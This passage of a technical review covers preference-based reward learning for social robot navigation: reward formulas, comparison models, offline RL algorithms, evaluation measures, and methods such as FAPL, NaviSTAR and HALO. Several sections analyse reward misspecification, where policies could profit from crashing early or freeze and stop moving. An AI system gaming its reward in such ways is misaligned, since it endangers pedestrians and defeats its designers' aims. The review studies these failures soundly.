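# Robot navigation learned from human preferences and implicit feedback: safety and goal-reaching compared

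## The navigation task, learned rewards and the measures of safety and success

Social robot navigation is the problem of getting a mobile robot to a goal through a space that people are also using. Delivery robots on pavements and carts in hospital corridors both face it. The robot has to reach its goal, preferably soon, without hitting anyone or making people jump aside. These aims conflict because a robot that stands still rarely hits anyone but doesn't reach its goal.

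Early systems relied on geometric rules. One of the best known, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), computes at each moment a velocity that avoids a collision, provided everyone else also does their share to avoid one. Since about 2017, many research groups have used reinforcement learning instead, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers usually write a formula for the reward, but in preference-based reinforcement learning it comes from a reward model, a network that learns from records of which behaviour people judged better. Most of the evidence on whether the resulting robots are safer, and whether any added safety makes them reach their goals less often, comes from simulations or small sets of real runs.

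### A room with six people

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulate a small version of the problem in *SPLC* (Social Preference Learning for Crowd Robot Navigation). Six pedestrians start on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side. ORCA steers them, and each gets a new random destination on arriving, so they keep walking. The robot has to reach its own target.

The usual formal description of the task is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the robot takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. In this room the state has 48 numbers. Six describe the robot: its distance to the goal, preferred speed, radius, heading and two components of velocity. Each pedestrian adds seven: two for position and two for velocity, both from the robot's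 point of view, the person's radius, the distance to the robot, and the sum of the two radii, which is the distance at which they touch. The state leaves out the pedestrians' destinations, which no sensor can measure, so Chen, Fu and colleagues treat the process as partially observable.

An action is a pair of velocity commands, a forward speed between 0 and 1 and a turning rate between −1 and 1. So the robot can slow down and turn, but it cannot back away. A policy maps each state to a probability distribution over such commands, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

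$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead carries about 37% of its face value. Nothing in this description mentions safety or courtesy. Both have to enter through r_t.

### Why the formula is hard to write

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used a hand-written reward taken from earlier work. The robot receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. If it comes within 0.2 metres of a person without touching them, it receives −0.1 + d/2, where d is the gap in metres, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the gap widens to 0.2 metres. It receives zero for every other step.

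The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) reports that every work it covers uses reward terms for arrival, collision and uncomfortable closeness, but the weights differ between published rewards. In the 2018 formula, the collision penalty is a quarter of the arrival reward. In *OpenSocInt* (2026), a training simulator, both are 500 points, and in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) the penalty is 20 and the reward is 10. The ratio of collision penalty to arrival reward therefore varies eightfold across these three. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) calls such coefficients, including its own, "largely arbitrary".

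The 2018 reward formula is also sparse. Every action away from the goal and from people earns zero, so an untrained robot moving at random gets almost nothing to learn from. Chen, Liu and colleagues addressed this by first training their network to imitate 3,000 demonstration runs by ORCA. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the common explanation that learning is slow because the reward signal takes very long to travel back from the goal to the starting states.

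Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, attribute slow learning to the small size of the rewarded region rather than to the delay before reward. They solved a simplified model in which an agent learns to end up on a moving target. When only a small area around the target earns reward, learning time grows roughly as exp(E/2)/E, where E is the square of the initial miss, measured in target sizes. By their formula, starting four target sizes off instead of three makes learning more than ten times slower. Giving the reward only at the end of the run slows learning much less, and the agent first learns to reach the target, then straightens its path. Their agent commits to all its velocities in advance, meets no obstacles and does not learn by passing value estimates back from state to state, which is the mechanism that the common explanation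 relies on. Still, the result is a good reason to think that the small size of the rewarded region causes much of the slowdown.

Engineers usually respond by rewarding progress. The H2INT reward adds 4 points for every metre the robot moves closer to its goal, as long as nobody is within 0.25 metres. The robot then gets feedback on nearly every step, but only about local progress. *Think before Go* (2026), a paper on robots that look for the place shown in a photograph, describes how this leads the agent to rock left and right or backtrack in ambiguous corridors, while its net progress stays small and noisy. Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that relying on distance in a crowd produces unnatural or short-sighted routes. The first steps of a detour around the crowd earn less reward than the first steps into it.

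Some arithmetic on the H2INT weights shows how large the effect can be. Across an 8-metre room, progress alone is worth about 31 points before discounting, three times the bonus for arriving. A robot that covered 7 metres and then hit someone would collect 28 − 20 = 8 points, less a small charge for time, and would come out ahead of a robot that waited. (This assumes that the collision ends the run. It does not follow that policies trained on this reward behave so, because avoiding the collision pays better still.)

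In a fully observed process, adding a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s and s′ are successive states and Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that this classical guarantee depends on full observation. It therefore does not cover a crowd, where people's destinations are private.

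Raising the collision penalty risks causing the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* defines this as what happens when the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity: the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Better forecasts of where people will walk do not solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even with everyone's exact trajectory, a planner that doesn't account for people's readiness to make room will still pick a highly evasive move.

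Learned policies can also freeze, in their case because the reward favors standing still. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained simulated crowds under different collision penalties. With 12 agents crossing a circle, agents arrived reliably at a penalty of about 0.05 and did worse at higher or lower values. With 50 agents at a crossing of two corridors, they raised the penalty as high as 20. The share of agents that arrived fell, and most stayed where they were. Their measure of energy use was best in that condition because standing still uses little energy. These were animated characters who all learned at once, so a real robot may freeze at a quite different penalty.

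*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies the tip of a robot arm moving among pillars. Its preliminary runs ended at the first collision, and without an added safety term, the policy's collision rate reached 100% during training. This may be partly because an early crash avoids the penalty for each further step.

Hand-written rewards can still work, at least in simulation. Zhang and colleagues wrote one with a smooth penalty for closeness that weakens as the crowd gets denser. Their simulated robot made 86.4% of its trips without a collision among 21 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 metre arena, compared with 79.6% without the closeness penalty. With the penalty, it stood still less than 1% of the time. The case for learning the reward is narrower than its advocates sometimes suggest. It is that every further courtesy, such as not cutting through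 a group in conversation, needs another term and another weight, and the weights interact in ways that only show up after training.

### From judgements to a policy

Preference-based methods replace the formula in four steps:

1. Engineers collect behaviour, either from a robot that is still learning or from recordings.
2. They collect preference labels, records of which of two or more behaviours was better. The judge is normally a person, though it can be a rule or another model.
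3. They fit a reward model to the labels.
4. They train a policy on the reward model's output, just as they would on a hand-written reward.

In *SPLC*, the recordings contain 500,000 steps, and the reward model learns from 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments. The model assigns a number to every step, and a segment's score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

The third step needs a link between scores and choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons of two. If segment A has score s_A and segment B has score s_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

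$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Training then adjusts the network so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where y is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so surprising labels move the scores more than expected ones. Labels between 0 and 1 are possible as well, for a judge who leans one way without being sure.

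The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing and a learned reward has no natural zero. If all segments have the same length and a score is the plain sum of its steps, a reward model fits the labels exactly as well as a copy that adds a constant to every step. Policies trained on the two may well behave differently. A positive constant rewards every extra step, which gives the robot a reason to dawdle, while a negative one penalizes every extra step, which gives it a reason to end the run quickly by any means, including a crash.

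### Learning from recordings

Trial and error among real pedestrians is slow and potentially dangerous, so several of the methods use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. The resulting policy can outperform the behavior in the recordings. The simulated runs that Chen, Fu and colleagues recorded succeeded 76.2% of the time, and one policy trained on them with a hand-written reward succeeded in 93.4% of its tests.

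The difficulty lies in actions that the recordings do not contain. Most of these algorithms learn a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Suppose no recorded robot ever drove at full speed into the gap between two people. The network still produces a Q-value for doing so, and by accident it may be high. A policy that seeks high Q-values will find precisely such accidents, and without new trials nothing corrects them. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, a method that learns a reward from camera images, list the forms of the trouble: a mismatch between the data and the policy's own behaviour, overestimated Q-values, and errors that spread from one estimate to the next. Three algorithms recur in the studies, each with its own defence:

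- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the Q-value of an unrecorded action; it estimates how good a state is from the better actions that the data contain there. The policy then imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than that estimate.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty during training that pushes down the Q-values of actions the policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. An action absent from the data therefore tends to look poor, and the policy has little reason to choose it.
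- TD3-BC takes a standard algorithm for continuous commands, TD3, and adds a behaviour-cloning term, which charges the policy for the squared distance between its command and the recorded one. The policy departs from the recording only where the expected gain outweighs the charge.

The choice of algorithm can greatly affect success. With the same recordings and hand-written reward, the success rate in 500 simulated tests by Chen, Fu and colleagues was 93.4% under IQL, 82.4% under TD3-BC and 36.4% under CQL. A comparison between two rewards therefore means little unless both are tested with the same algorithm.

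HALO and CHOP, two methods discussed later, both use recordings of real robots from *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022). Four people, including the paper's two first authors, used a joystick to drive a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. The dataset contains 138 drives covering 25 miles in 8.7 hours, with camera images, laser scans and joystick commands. Some drives took place near the football stadium on game days.

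Labels on each drive show which of 12 kinds of social situation occurred. Moving with the flow of traffic occurs in 74 drives and a large crowd in 27, but a blind corner occurs in only 6. The driver always walked about two metres behind the robot, and passers-by who noticed the driver may have behaved differently than they would around a robot on its own.

SCAND also gives a reason not to treat one driver's habits as the standard. Karnan and colleagues took 16 drives by two people along the same road and trained a classifier on 12 of them to identify the driver from ten seconds of data. It was right 74.48% of the time on the remaining four. Four drives are not many, but the result fits the view that there is more than one polite way to navigate a street.

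### Explicit and implicit feedback

Choosing the better of two paths takes time and attention, but people near a robot react to it anyway. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call feedback explicit when a person gives it deliberately in a form that a program can use directly, such as a button press or a slider setting. Implicit feedback comes through indirect channels. Their examples include gestures, spoken remarks, facial expressions and error-related potentials (ErrPs), which are brain responses, measurable on the scalp, that follow the perception of an error. In the narrower sense that suits navigation, implicit feedback is evaluative information from what people do or feel anyway, without being asked for a rating.

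Interventions are hard to classify as explicit or implicit feedback, because someone who grabs the joystick acts deliberately, but to prevent a crash rather than to teach the robot. Long stretches without an intervention are also ambiguous. Metz and colleagues note that when people can speak up at any time, silence may count as agreement. It may also mean that the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

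Explicit labels enter the loss almost unchanged, but implicit feedback such as a frown or a brain signal needs an additional model, a statistical decoder, to turn it into labels, and the decoder makes mistakes. If it gets one label in five wrong at random, a true preference probability of 0.73 appears in the data as 0.64, and the score difference that the Bradley-Terry model infers shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. The model then underestimates the strength of the preference but still ranks the two options correctly, although with few labels the ranking can be wrong too.

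### What the studies measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of runs that reach the goal; some studies count a run only if it had no collision |
| Collision rate | Share of runs in which the robot hits a person or an object |
| Timeout rate | Share of runs that reach the time limit with neither a collision nor an arrival |
| Clearance | Smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle or person during a run |
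| Relative path length | Length of the robot's path divided by the length of an expert's path |
| Fréchet distance | Largest gap between the robot's path and the expert's, under the most favourable pacing along both |
| SPL | Success weighted by path length: the average over runs of success times the ratio of shortest to actual path |

Success needs the most careful definition, because a policy that reaches the goal in over 98% of runs, like that of Zhang and colleagues, can have a success rate of 86% if runs with collisions don't count. The collision rate alone can hide excessive caution, which shows up in timeouts. In one comparison by Chen, Fu and colleagues, a TD3-BC policy with a hand-written reward collided in 13.0% of runs and timed out in 4.6%. A reward learned from human labels cut collisions to 7.0%, but timeouts rose to 30.8% and success fell from 82.4% to 62.2%.

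Two of the measures compare the robot's path with an expert's. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect the robot and the expert as each follows its own path from start to finish, if both may slow down or pause but never go back. It is large for any run that stops far from the goal, since the leash has to span the two end points. Relative path length, by contrast, can make a failed run look good, because a robot that stops early has a short path. Seneviratne and colleagues average both measures over failed as well as successful runs. In one of their outdoor tests, a policy that never reached the goal had a relative path length of 0.213, nominally the best in its group, and a Fréchet distance of 10.7 metres.

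SPL avoids that trap by giving failures zero:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \, \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

Here N is the number of runs, S_i is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest possible path from start to goal, and p_i is the length of the path the robot took. A successful run along a path 25% longer than necessary scores 0.8. The shortest path is calculated without regard to people, so a robot that takes a wider route to leave them room gets a lower SPL. A low value can therefore result from poor navigation or from leaving people room, and only measuring clearance or comparing the robot with human drivers can distinguish the two.

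Interpreting a success rate requires knowing the number of runs as well as the definition of success. Seneviratne and colleagues tested each method 10 times per scene on a real robot. Eight successes in 10 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94% for the true success rate. Chen, Fu and colleagues report a 94.6% success rate for one policy over 500 simulated runs, which gives a narrower interval of 92% to 96%.

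## Asking people to compare trajectories while the robot trains

The idea of learning from comparisons came to robot navigation from video games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. They needed thousands of answers. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) called that number prohibitive for robots in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*. The researchers who brought comparisons to navigation therefore worked mainly on learning more from each answer.

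### FAPL

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, introduced FAPL, a method that asks people to compare trajectories while the robot trains. The robot trains in a simulated open space of 22 by 20 metres. ORCA steers the pedestrians, who avoid one another but do not detect the robot, so the robot cannot learn to make them give way. The robot has a 90-degree field of view and no data on how fast the pedestrians are walking.

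An untrained robot moves at random, and people who compare two aimless clips teach it very little. FAPL therefore fills the robot's memory, the replay buffer, with better material before anyone answers a question. Some of it comes from exploration driven by curiosity. For 3,000 episodes the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r(s) = \log\left(1 + \bar{d}_k(s)\right)$$

Here d̄_k(s) is the average distance from state s to the k most similar recorded states. An average distance of 1 gives a reward of 0.69 and a distance of 3 gives 1.39, while a robot that keeps returning to the same corner gets almost no reward. The first 1,000 episodes are too incoherent to show to people, so Wang and colleagues use them only later, to train the policy.

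For the remaining trajectories, the researchers steered the simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard and stored these demonstrations in the same buffer, without rewards. People comparing trajectories can prefer another run to a clumsy demonstration, whereas a robot that simply imitated the demonstrations would copy their clumsiness.

Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons, each between two segments of 35 steps, or about 15 seconds. They could choose either segment or neither. Watching all the segments one after the other at normal speed would take 12.5 hours.

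The program chooses the pairs itself, which is called active query selection. FAPL selects the pairs whose outcome the current reward model predicts with the least confidence. If the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, the answer carries one bit of information, compared with an average of 0.29 bits if it gives one segment a 95% chance. But the model may also predict 50% because the two segments are equally good, and then the answer is mostly noise. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, instead trained several reward models from different starting points and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In their tests, this worked better than the other selection rules they tried.

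Each time the raters' answers change the reward model, FAPL recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer. It has to do this because its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), is off-policy, meaning it learns from old steps as well as new ones. Without this relabelling, the old steps would carry rewards from outdated models, and the policy would learn from several versions of the raters' judgement at once. Seneviratne and colleagues credit an earlier method, PEBBLE, with using relabelling and a phase of unsupervised exploration to learn more from each comparison.

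Wang and colleagues compared FAPL with three learned policies, CADRL, SARL and RGL, all trained on the hand-written 2018 reward described earlier, which was introduced with SARL. They also tested APL, a version of FAPL with the same number of comparisons but no curiosity phase or demonstrations. Discomfort is the share of time the robot spends within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian.

| Method | Reward | Discomfort, 5 pedestrians | Discomfort, 15 pedestrians | Time to goal, 15 pedestrians |
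|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Hand-written | 20.3% | 43.5% | 41.3 s |
| SARL | Hand-written | 13.7% | 25.1% | 38.7 s |
| RGL | Hand-written | 28.8% | 47.4% | 32.7 s |
| APL | From comparisons | 2.9% | 6.1% | 31.9 s |
| FAPL | From comparisons | 1.8% | 4.8% | 34.1 s |

With 15 pedestrians, FAPL spent about a fifth as much time too close to people as SARL did, and it arrived sooner. But the comparison favours the learned reward, because the 2018 formula penalizes the robot only within 0.2 metres of a person. Policies trained on it were not penalized for being 0.2 to 0.3 metres away, which the test counted as too close. The networks and learning algorithms also differed, and RGL was designed for a robot that sees in all directions. The times call for some caution too, since CADRL's 41.3 seconds is longer than the 40-second limit on a run.

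It is harder to tell whether the robot reached its goal more often with FAPL, because Wang and colleagues show success, collision and timeout rates only as bars in a chart. They ran 500 test scenarios for each crowd size and describe the learned baselines as competitive with FAPL among 5 pedestrians but increasingly worse as the crowd grows. So there is no sign that the robot reached its goal less often in exchange for the extra comfort, though the size of any gain is unclear.

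APL alone produced most of the drop in discomfort. FAPL, which adds curiosity and demonstrations, lowered discomfort a little further and sped up learning. It started behind APL but overtook it after about 3,000 episodes. Both versions used the same number of comparisons, but FAPL took more human work because people also had to provide 500 demonstrations.

Ten people then walked around a real robot in 18 tests without knowing which policy controlled it. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot found FAPL more comfortable than APL and SARL. The others had little close contact to judge by and gave all three policies middling scores for comfort. One participant complained that SARL "always stopped immediately". SARL may not have caused all of those stops, because Wang and colleagues had set the robot to halt whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees,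 to protect the hardware.

### NaviSTAR

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *NaviSTAR*, kept FAPL's training procedure and replaced the network. The new one, a graph transformer, represents the robot and each pedestrian as points in a graph and learns how much attention each should pay to the others, both at a given moment and over time. More than ten supervisors made 5,000 comparisons, over three times as many as for FAPL. (The reward from human labels in the offline tests by Chen, Fu and colleagues derives from NaviSTAR.)

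The group also trained policies with only one of the two ingredients, which gives a better idea of what the comparisons contribute. Eight people, seven of them men, shared a space with a real robot running each of the four policies and rated its comfort and naturalness on a scale from 20 to 100.

| Network | Hand-written reward | Reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Older recurrent network | 80 | 89 |
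| Graph transformer | 86 | 93 |

Learning from comparisons raised ratings by 9 points with the old network and 7 with the new one, somewhat more than changing the network did. The policies with a learned reward also used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not account for the whole gain. The differences are small for a study of this size. If each person rated each policy once, a single answer one step higher would raise an average by 1.25 points. The ratings also measure how people felt about the robot, not how often it reached its goal.

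In simulation, the ranking depended on the conditions. The researchers designed a "social score" with a maximum of 100 that combines travel time, closeness to people and failures. When the robot could see only 90 degrees, the old network with the learned reward scored 89.3 and the transformer with the hand-written reward scored 85.1. In a test with 10 pedestrians, the transformer scored higher, at 99.2 to the old network's 95.7. The score is a poor guide to whether safety reduces goal-reaching, because it adds collisions and timeouts together and gives them a weight of only 0.25. A policy that fails in 20% of its runs therefore loses just 5 points.

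### Using comparisons only to choose settings

FAPL and NaviSTAR learn a whole reward function from comparisons and must retrain the policy as the reward changes. Two years before FAPL, Choi and colleagues at NAVER Labs avoided most of that work by training a single adjustable policy in advance and using people's answers only to choose its settings.

Three of the seven settings shape the reward: the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the shortest acceptable time to a collision with another agent, and the penalty for going below that time. The other four cap the robot's speed, acceleration, turning rate and turning acceleration. During training, ten simulated robots share a maze, each with randomly drawn settings. The policy receives these settings as an extra input, so it learns to drive under any combination. The adjustable policy averaged a reward of 181 over 27 tests, compared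 with 175 for policies trained separately for each combination, although the difference varied widely between tests and each approach did better in some.

A Bradley-Terry model then assigns a score to each combination of settings rather than to each step of a run. The network that computes the scores also estimates its own uncertainty, and the program uses both numbers to choose its questions:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(w) = \mu(w) + \sigma(w)$$

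μ is the estimated score of settings w, and σ is the uncertainty. Settings with a score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 have a UCB of 1.1, while settings with a score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.8 have a UCB of 1.4, so they are more worth trying. Each question compares a combination of settings from the ten with the best estimated scores with one from the ten with the highest UCBs. FAPL needs a reward model that is accurate wherever the robot might go, but this program only has to find one good combination, so it wastes few questions on clearly bad settings.

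Five people, three robotics researchers and two designers, answered 100 questions about a robot that delivers drinks in a café. The winning settings had nearly the strongest penalties available and kept the robot about 3.5 seconds away from a collision, but allowed a top speed of 1.04 metres per second, close to the maximum of 1.2. So the group wanted a robot that was cautious around people and still moved at about walking pace. The same five people preferred these settings to random ones in 27 of 30 further comparisons in simulation and in 28 of 30 comparisons of videos from a real café.

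Random settings are a weak baseline, and nobody tested the result against settings chosen by an engineer. Dance and Choi (2020) also mention that the model ignores differences between people. The method's main limit is that it has only seven numbers to adjust, and no combination of them can encode a rule such as going around two people who are talking. In return, the speed limits are hard limits, which Dance and Choi point out are difficult to impose through a reward, and the robot stops if it expects a collision within one second, whatever the raters prefer. Later policies with adjustable weights, such as the one in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024), also adapt without retraining.

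### What a viewer can judge from a clip

Choi and colleagues' participants could not tell from the simulated clips how fast the robot was going or how close it came to obstacles, a problem that affects every method in this section. The researchers therefore showed them the numbers as well.

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, tested how much the display affects people's feedback. They simulated a small wheeled robot driving past boxes and one standing person, and prepared 500 pairs of runs with the same start and goal. Each of 31 participants judged 25 of these pairs once in a virtual-reality headset, once in a video from above, and once in a video from the standing person's point of view. The order of the displays was random, and participants could not replay a clip or declare a tie. This produced 2,325 preference labels.

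When the same person judged the same pair on two displays, their answers matched 69.2% of the time for the headset and the view from above, 68.6% for the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0% for the two videos. Guessing would give 50%. Nearly a third of the preferences changed between displays, but the display may not be the cause. People are inconsistent anyway, and the study did not measure this by showing anyone the same pair twice on the same display. If someone picks the run they really prefer 81% of the time, whatever the display, two of their answers will agree with a probability of 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%. Answers on the two videos also matched each other no better than they matched answers on the headset, which fits this explanation.

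The direction of the changes is better evidence for a real effect, because pure inconsistency would not favour one kind of path over another. When people's answers differed, they tended to prefer shorter and more direct paths on the flat screens, and sometimes ones that passed closer to the person. In the headset they favoured wider curves. However, de Heuvel and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences because they had not controlled how the two runs in a pair differed.

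They then trained a reward model and a policy on the labels from each display and ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation. The baseline had no preference reward.

| Labels from | Success | Collisions | Distance to the person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 94.2% | 5.8% | 1.33 m | 9.6 s |
| Video from above | 94.1% | 5.8% | 1.20 m | 9.7 s |
| First-person video | 94.9% | 4.9% | 1.28 m | 11.0 s |
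| No labels (baseline) | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.25 m | 9.8 s |

The differences in success and collisions are no larger than chance would produce in 1,000 runs. This is unsurprising, because the researchers removed every run with a collision before showing the pairs, so the labels contained no information about collisions. Collision avoidance still depended on the hand-written reward, which had a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the learned one. The distance to the person differed by 13 centimetres between the policy trained on labels from the headset and the one trained on labels from the view from above. The latter even passed slightly closer than the baseline, though some of this could be luck in training.

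A reward model trained on video clips receives exact distances from the simulator, while the viewer sees a small figure moving across a screen. If viewers barely notice whether the robot passes at 1.2 or 1.3 metres, their choices will hardly depend on it, and the reward model will learn to give the difference little weight. The policy can then pass closer to people to shorten its path. FAPL and NaviSTAR used a simulator that draws people as circles seen from above, so their raters may have been more tolerant of close passes than someone standing in the room would be. FAPL's low discomfort figures suggest that such raters still object when the robot comes within a few tens of centimetres.

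### The costs that led to offline methods

Every new batch of comparisons takes people's time. Chen, Fu and colleagues give the need to keep asking throughout training as their main reason for moving to recorded data. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise presents offline reward learning as a way to reduce repeated interaction with users. People also have to wait between batches because, as Dance and Choi explain, the learning algorithm in most earlier methods has to finish adapting to one set of answers before people can usefully give the next.

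The more serious obstacle is physical risk. FAPL's curiosity phase rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, including collisions. Running 3,000 episodes of this among real pedestrians would be too dangerous, so the robot explored only in simulation, with pedestrians that follow ORCA. Shin and colleagues note that asking people to compare two runs poses the same problem, because someone has to produce the runs either on a real robot, which can be unsafe, or in a simulator realistic enough for the judgement to carry over.

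They solved this by taking both runs from existing recordings, replaying them to a person, and training the policy offline on the resulting reward. In one demonstration, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. The robot learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise from comparisons of short segments, although no recording contained a full circuit. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined recorded data with live feedback. Their robot first learns a safe policy from recorded demonstrations, then improves it through live comparisons. They proved that more demonstrations reduce the amount of live learning needed, and tested the method on simulated control tasks.

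Recordings remove the risk and the waiting, but people still have to label them. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes human preferences as expensive and slow to collect in offline learning, and *PrefO2O* (2026) identifies the labelling needed for each new task as a limit on practical use.

Offline training also makes it harder to tell whether the labels helped. When Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in standard offline test sets with zero or another constant, many of the resulting policies did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, because the algorithms learned good behaviour from the recordings themselves. A high success rate after offline training is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward helped, unless the same algorithm does worse on the same recordings with a constant reward.

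## HALO: a reward learned offline from yes-or-no answers about camera images

HALO learns its reward from existing recordings, so nobody has to watch pairs of runs while a robot trains. Seneviratne and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025. They had annotators answer five yes-or-no questions about single frames from a robot's camera. A program combines the answers with the command the human driver gave at that moment to rank a set of possible actions, and a network learns a reward that reproduces the rankings.

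Most of the recordings come from SCAND, the campus drives described earlier. Each frame comes with a joystick command, which shows one acceptable action but nothing about the alternatives. The command to go straight is the same whether the driver had plenty of room on both sides or a wall on one of them. The five questions supply some of this missing information.

### From five answers to a ranking

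Four of the five questions are about whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up. The fifth is whether it is in danger. The 25 candidate actions are every pairing of five forward speeds with five turning rates, sampled around the driver's own command.

Each candidate gets a preference score from a Boltzmann distribution, a formula borrowed from physics in which an option becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The score depends on how far the action is from the driver's and on what the annotator answered. In simplified form,

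$$p(a) = \frac{e^{(h(a) - d(a))/T}}{\sum_b e^{(h(b) - d(b))/T}}$$

where d(a) is the distance between action a and the driver's action, h(a) is a score based on the answers, and the sum runs over all candidates b. The temperature T sets how quickly preference falls off.

Suppose the robot is driving down a corridor and someone is walking just ahead of it on the left. The driver went straight on. The annotator answers that the robot can turn right but not left. Take three candidates, let h be 0 for actions that the answers allow and −1 for actions that they rule out, and set T to 1. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

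| Action | Distance d | Answer score h | e^(h − d) | Preference score p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Slight right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Slight left | 0.5 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Straight on ranks first, then slight right, then slight left. Without the answers, the two turns would tie at 0.27 each, because they are equally far from what the driver did. A lower temperature would spread the scores further apart but leave the order unchanged.

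This method produces labels with little effort. The annotator looks at one picture, and the resulting ranking of 25 actions implies 300 pairwise comparisons. But the formula fills in most of those comparisons by assuming that actions closer to the driver's are better. The questions are also coarse. "Can the robot turn left?" does not distinguish a slight left from a sharp one, and an annotator may take "can" to mean that there is room or that it would be polite. A still frame also doesn't show how fast people are walking. Seneviratne and colleagues do not report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) report both for *CHOP*, a later method in which people compare whole paths.

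The driver's action has a distance of zero, so the simplified formula ranks it first unless the answers outweigh that advantage. This is the wrong default when the robot is about to hit something. The danger question identifies such frames, which then serve as negative examples that teach the reward model to score the recorded action low. Careful drivers rarely get into danger, so the training data also include about 100 truncated recordings of unsafe drives. Without them, the reward model would have learned almost entirely from good actions and had little basis for scoring the moments before a crash.

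### Fitting a reward to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model covers only comparisons of two options. For longer rankings, HALO uses the Plackett-Luce model, named partly after the statistician behind Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, which applied a probability model for orderings to election data. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: someone picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₍₁₎ is the reward of the action ranked first, r₍₂₎ that of the action ranked second, and K the number of actions, the probability of the whole ranking is

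$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). Training minimizes the loss, −log P, which raises the probability of the rankings in the data.

In the corridor example, suppose an untrained reward model gives a reward of 0.5 to going straight, 0 to the slight right and 1 to the slight left. The probability that straight ranks first is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0 + e^1), or 0.31. The probability that the slight right then ranks above the slight left is 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.31 × 0.27, about 0.08, and the loss is 2.49. Training lowers the reward of the slight left and raises the other two. Once the rewards are 1 for straight, 0.5 for the slight right and 0 for the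 slight left, the probability is 0.32 and the loss is 1.15.

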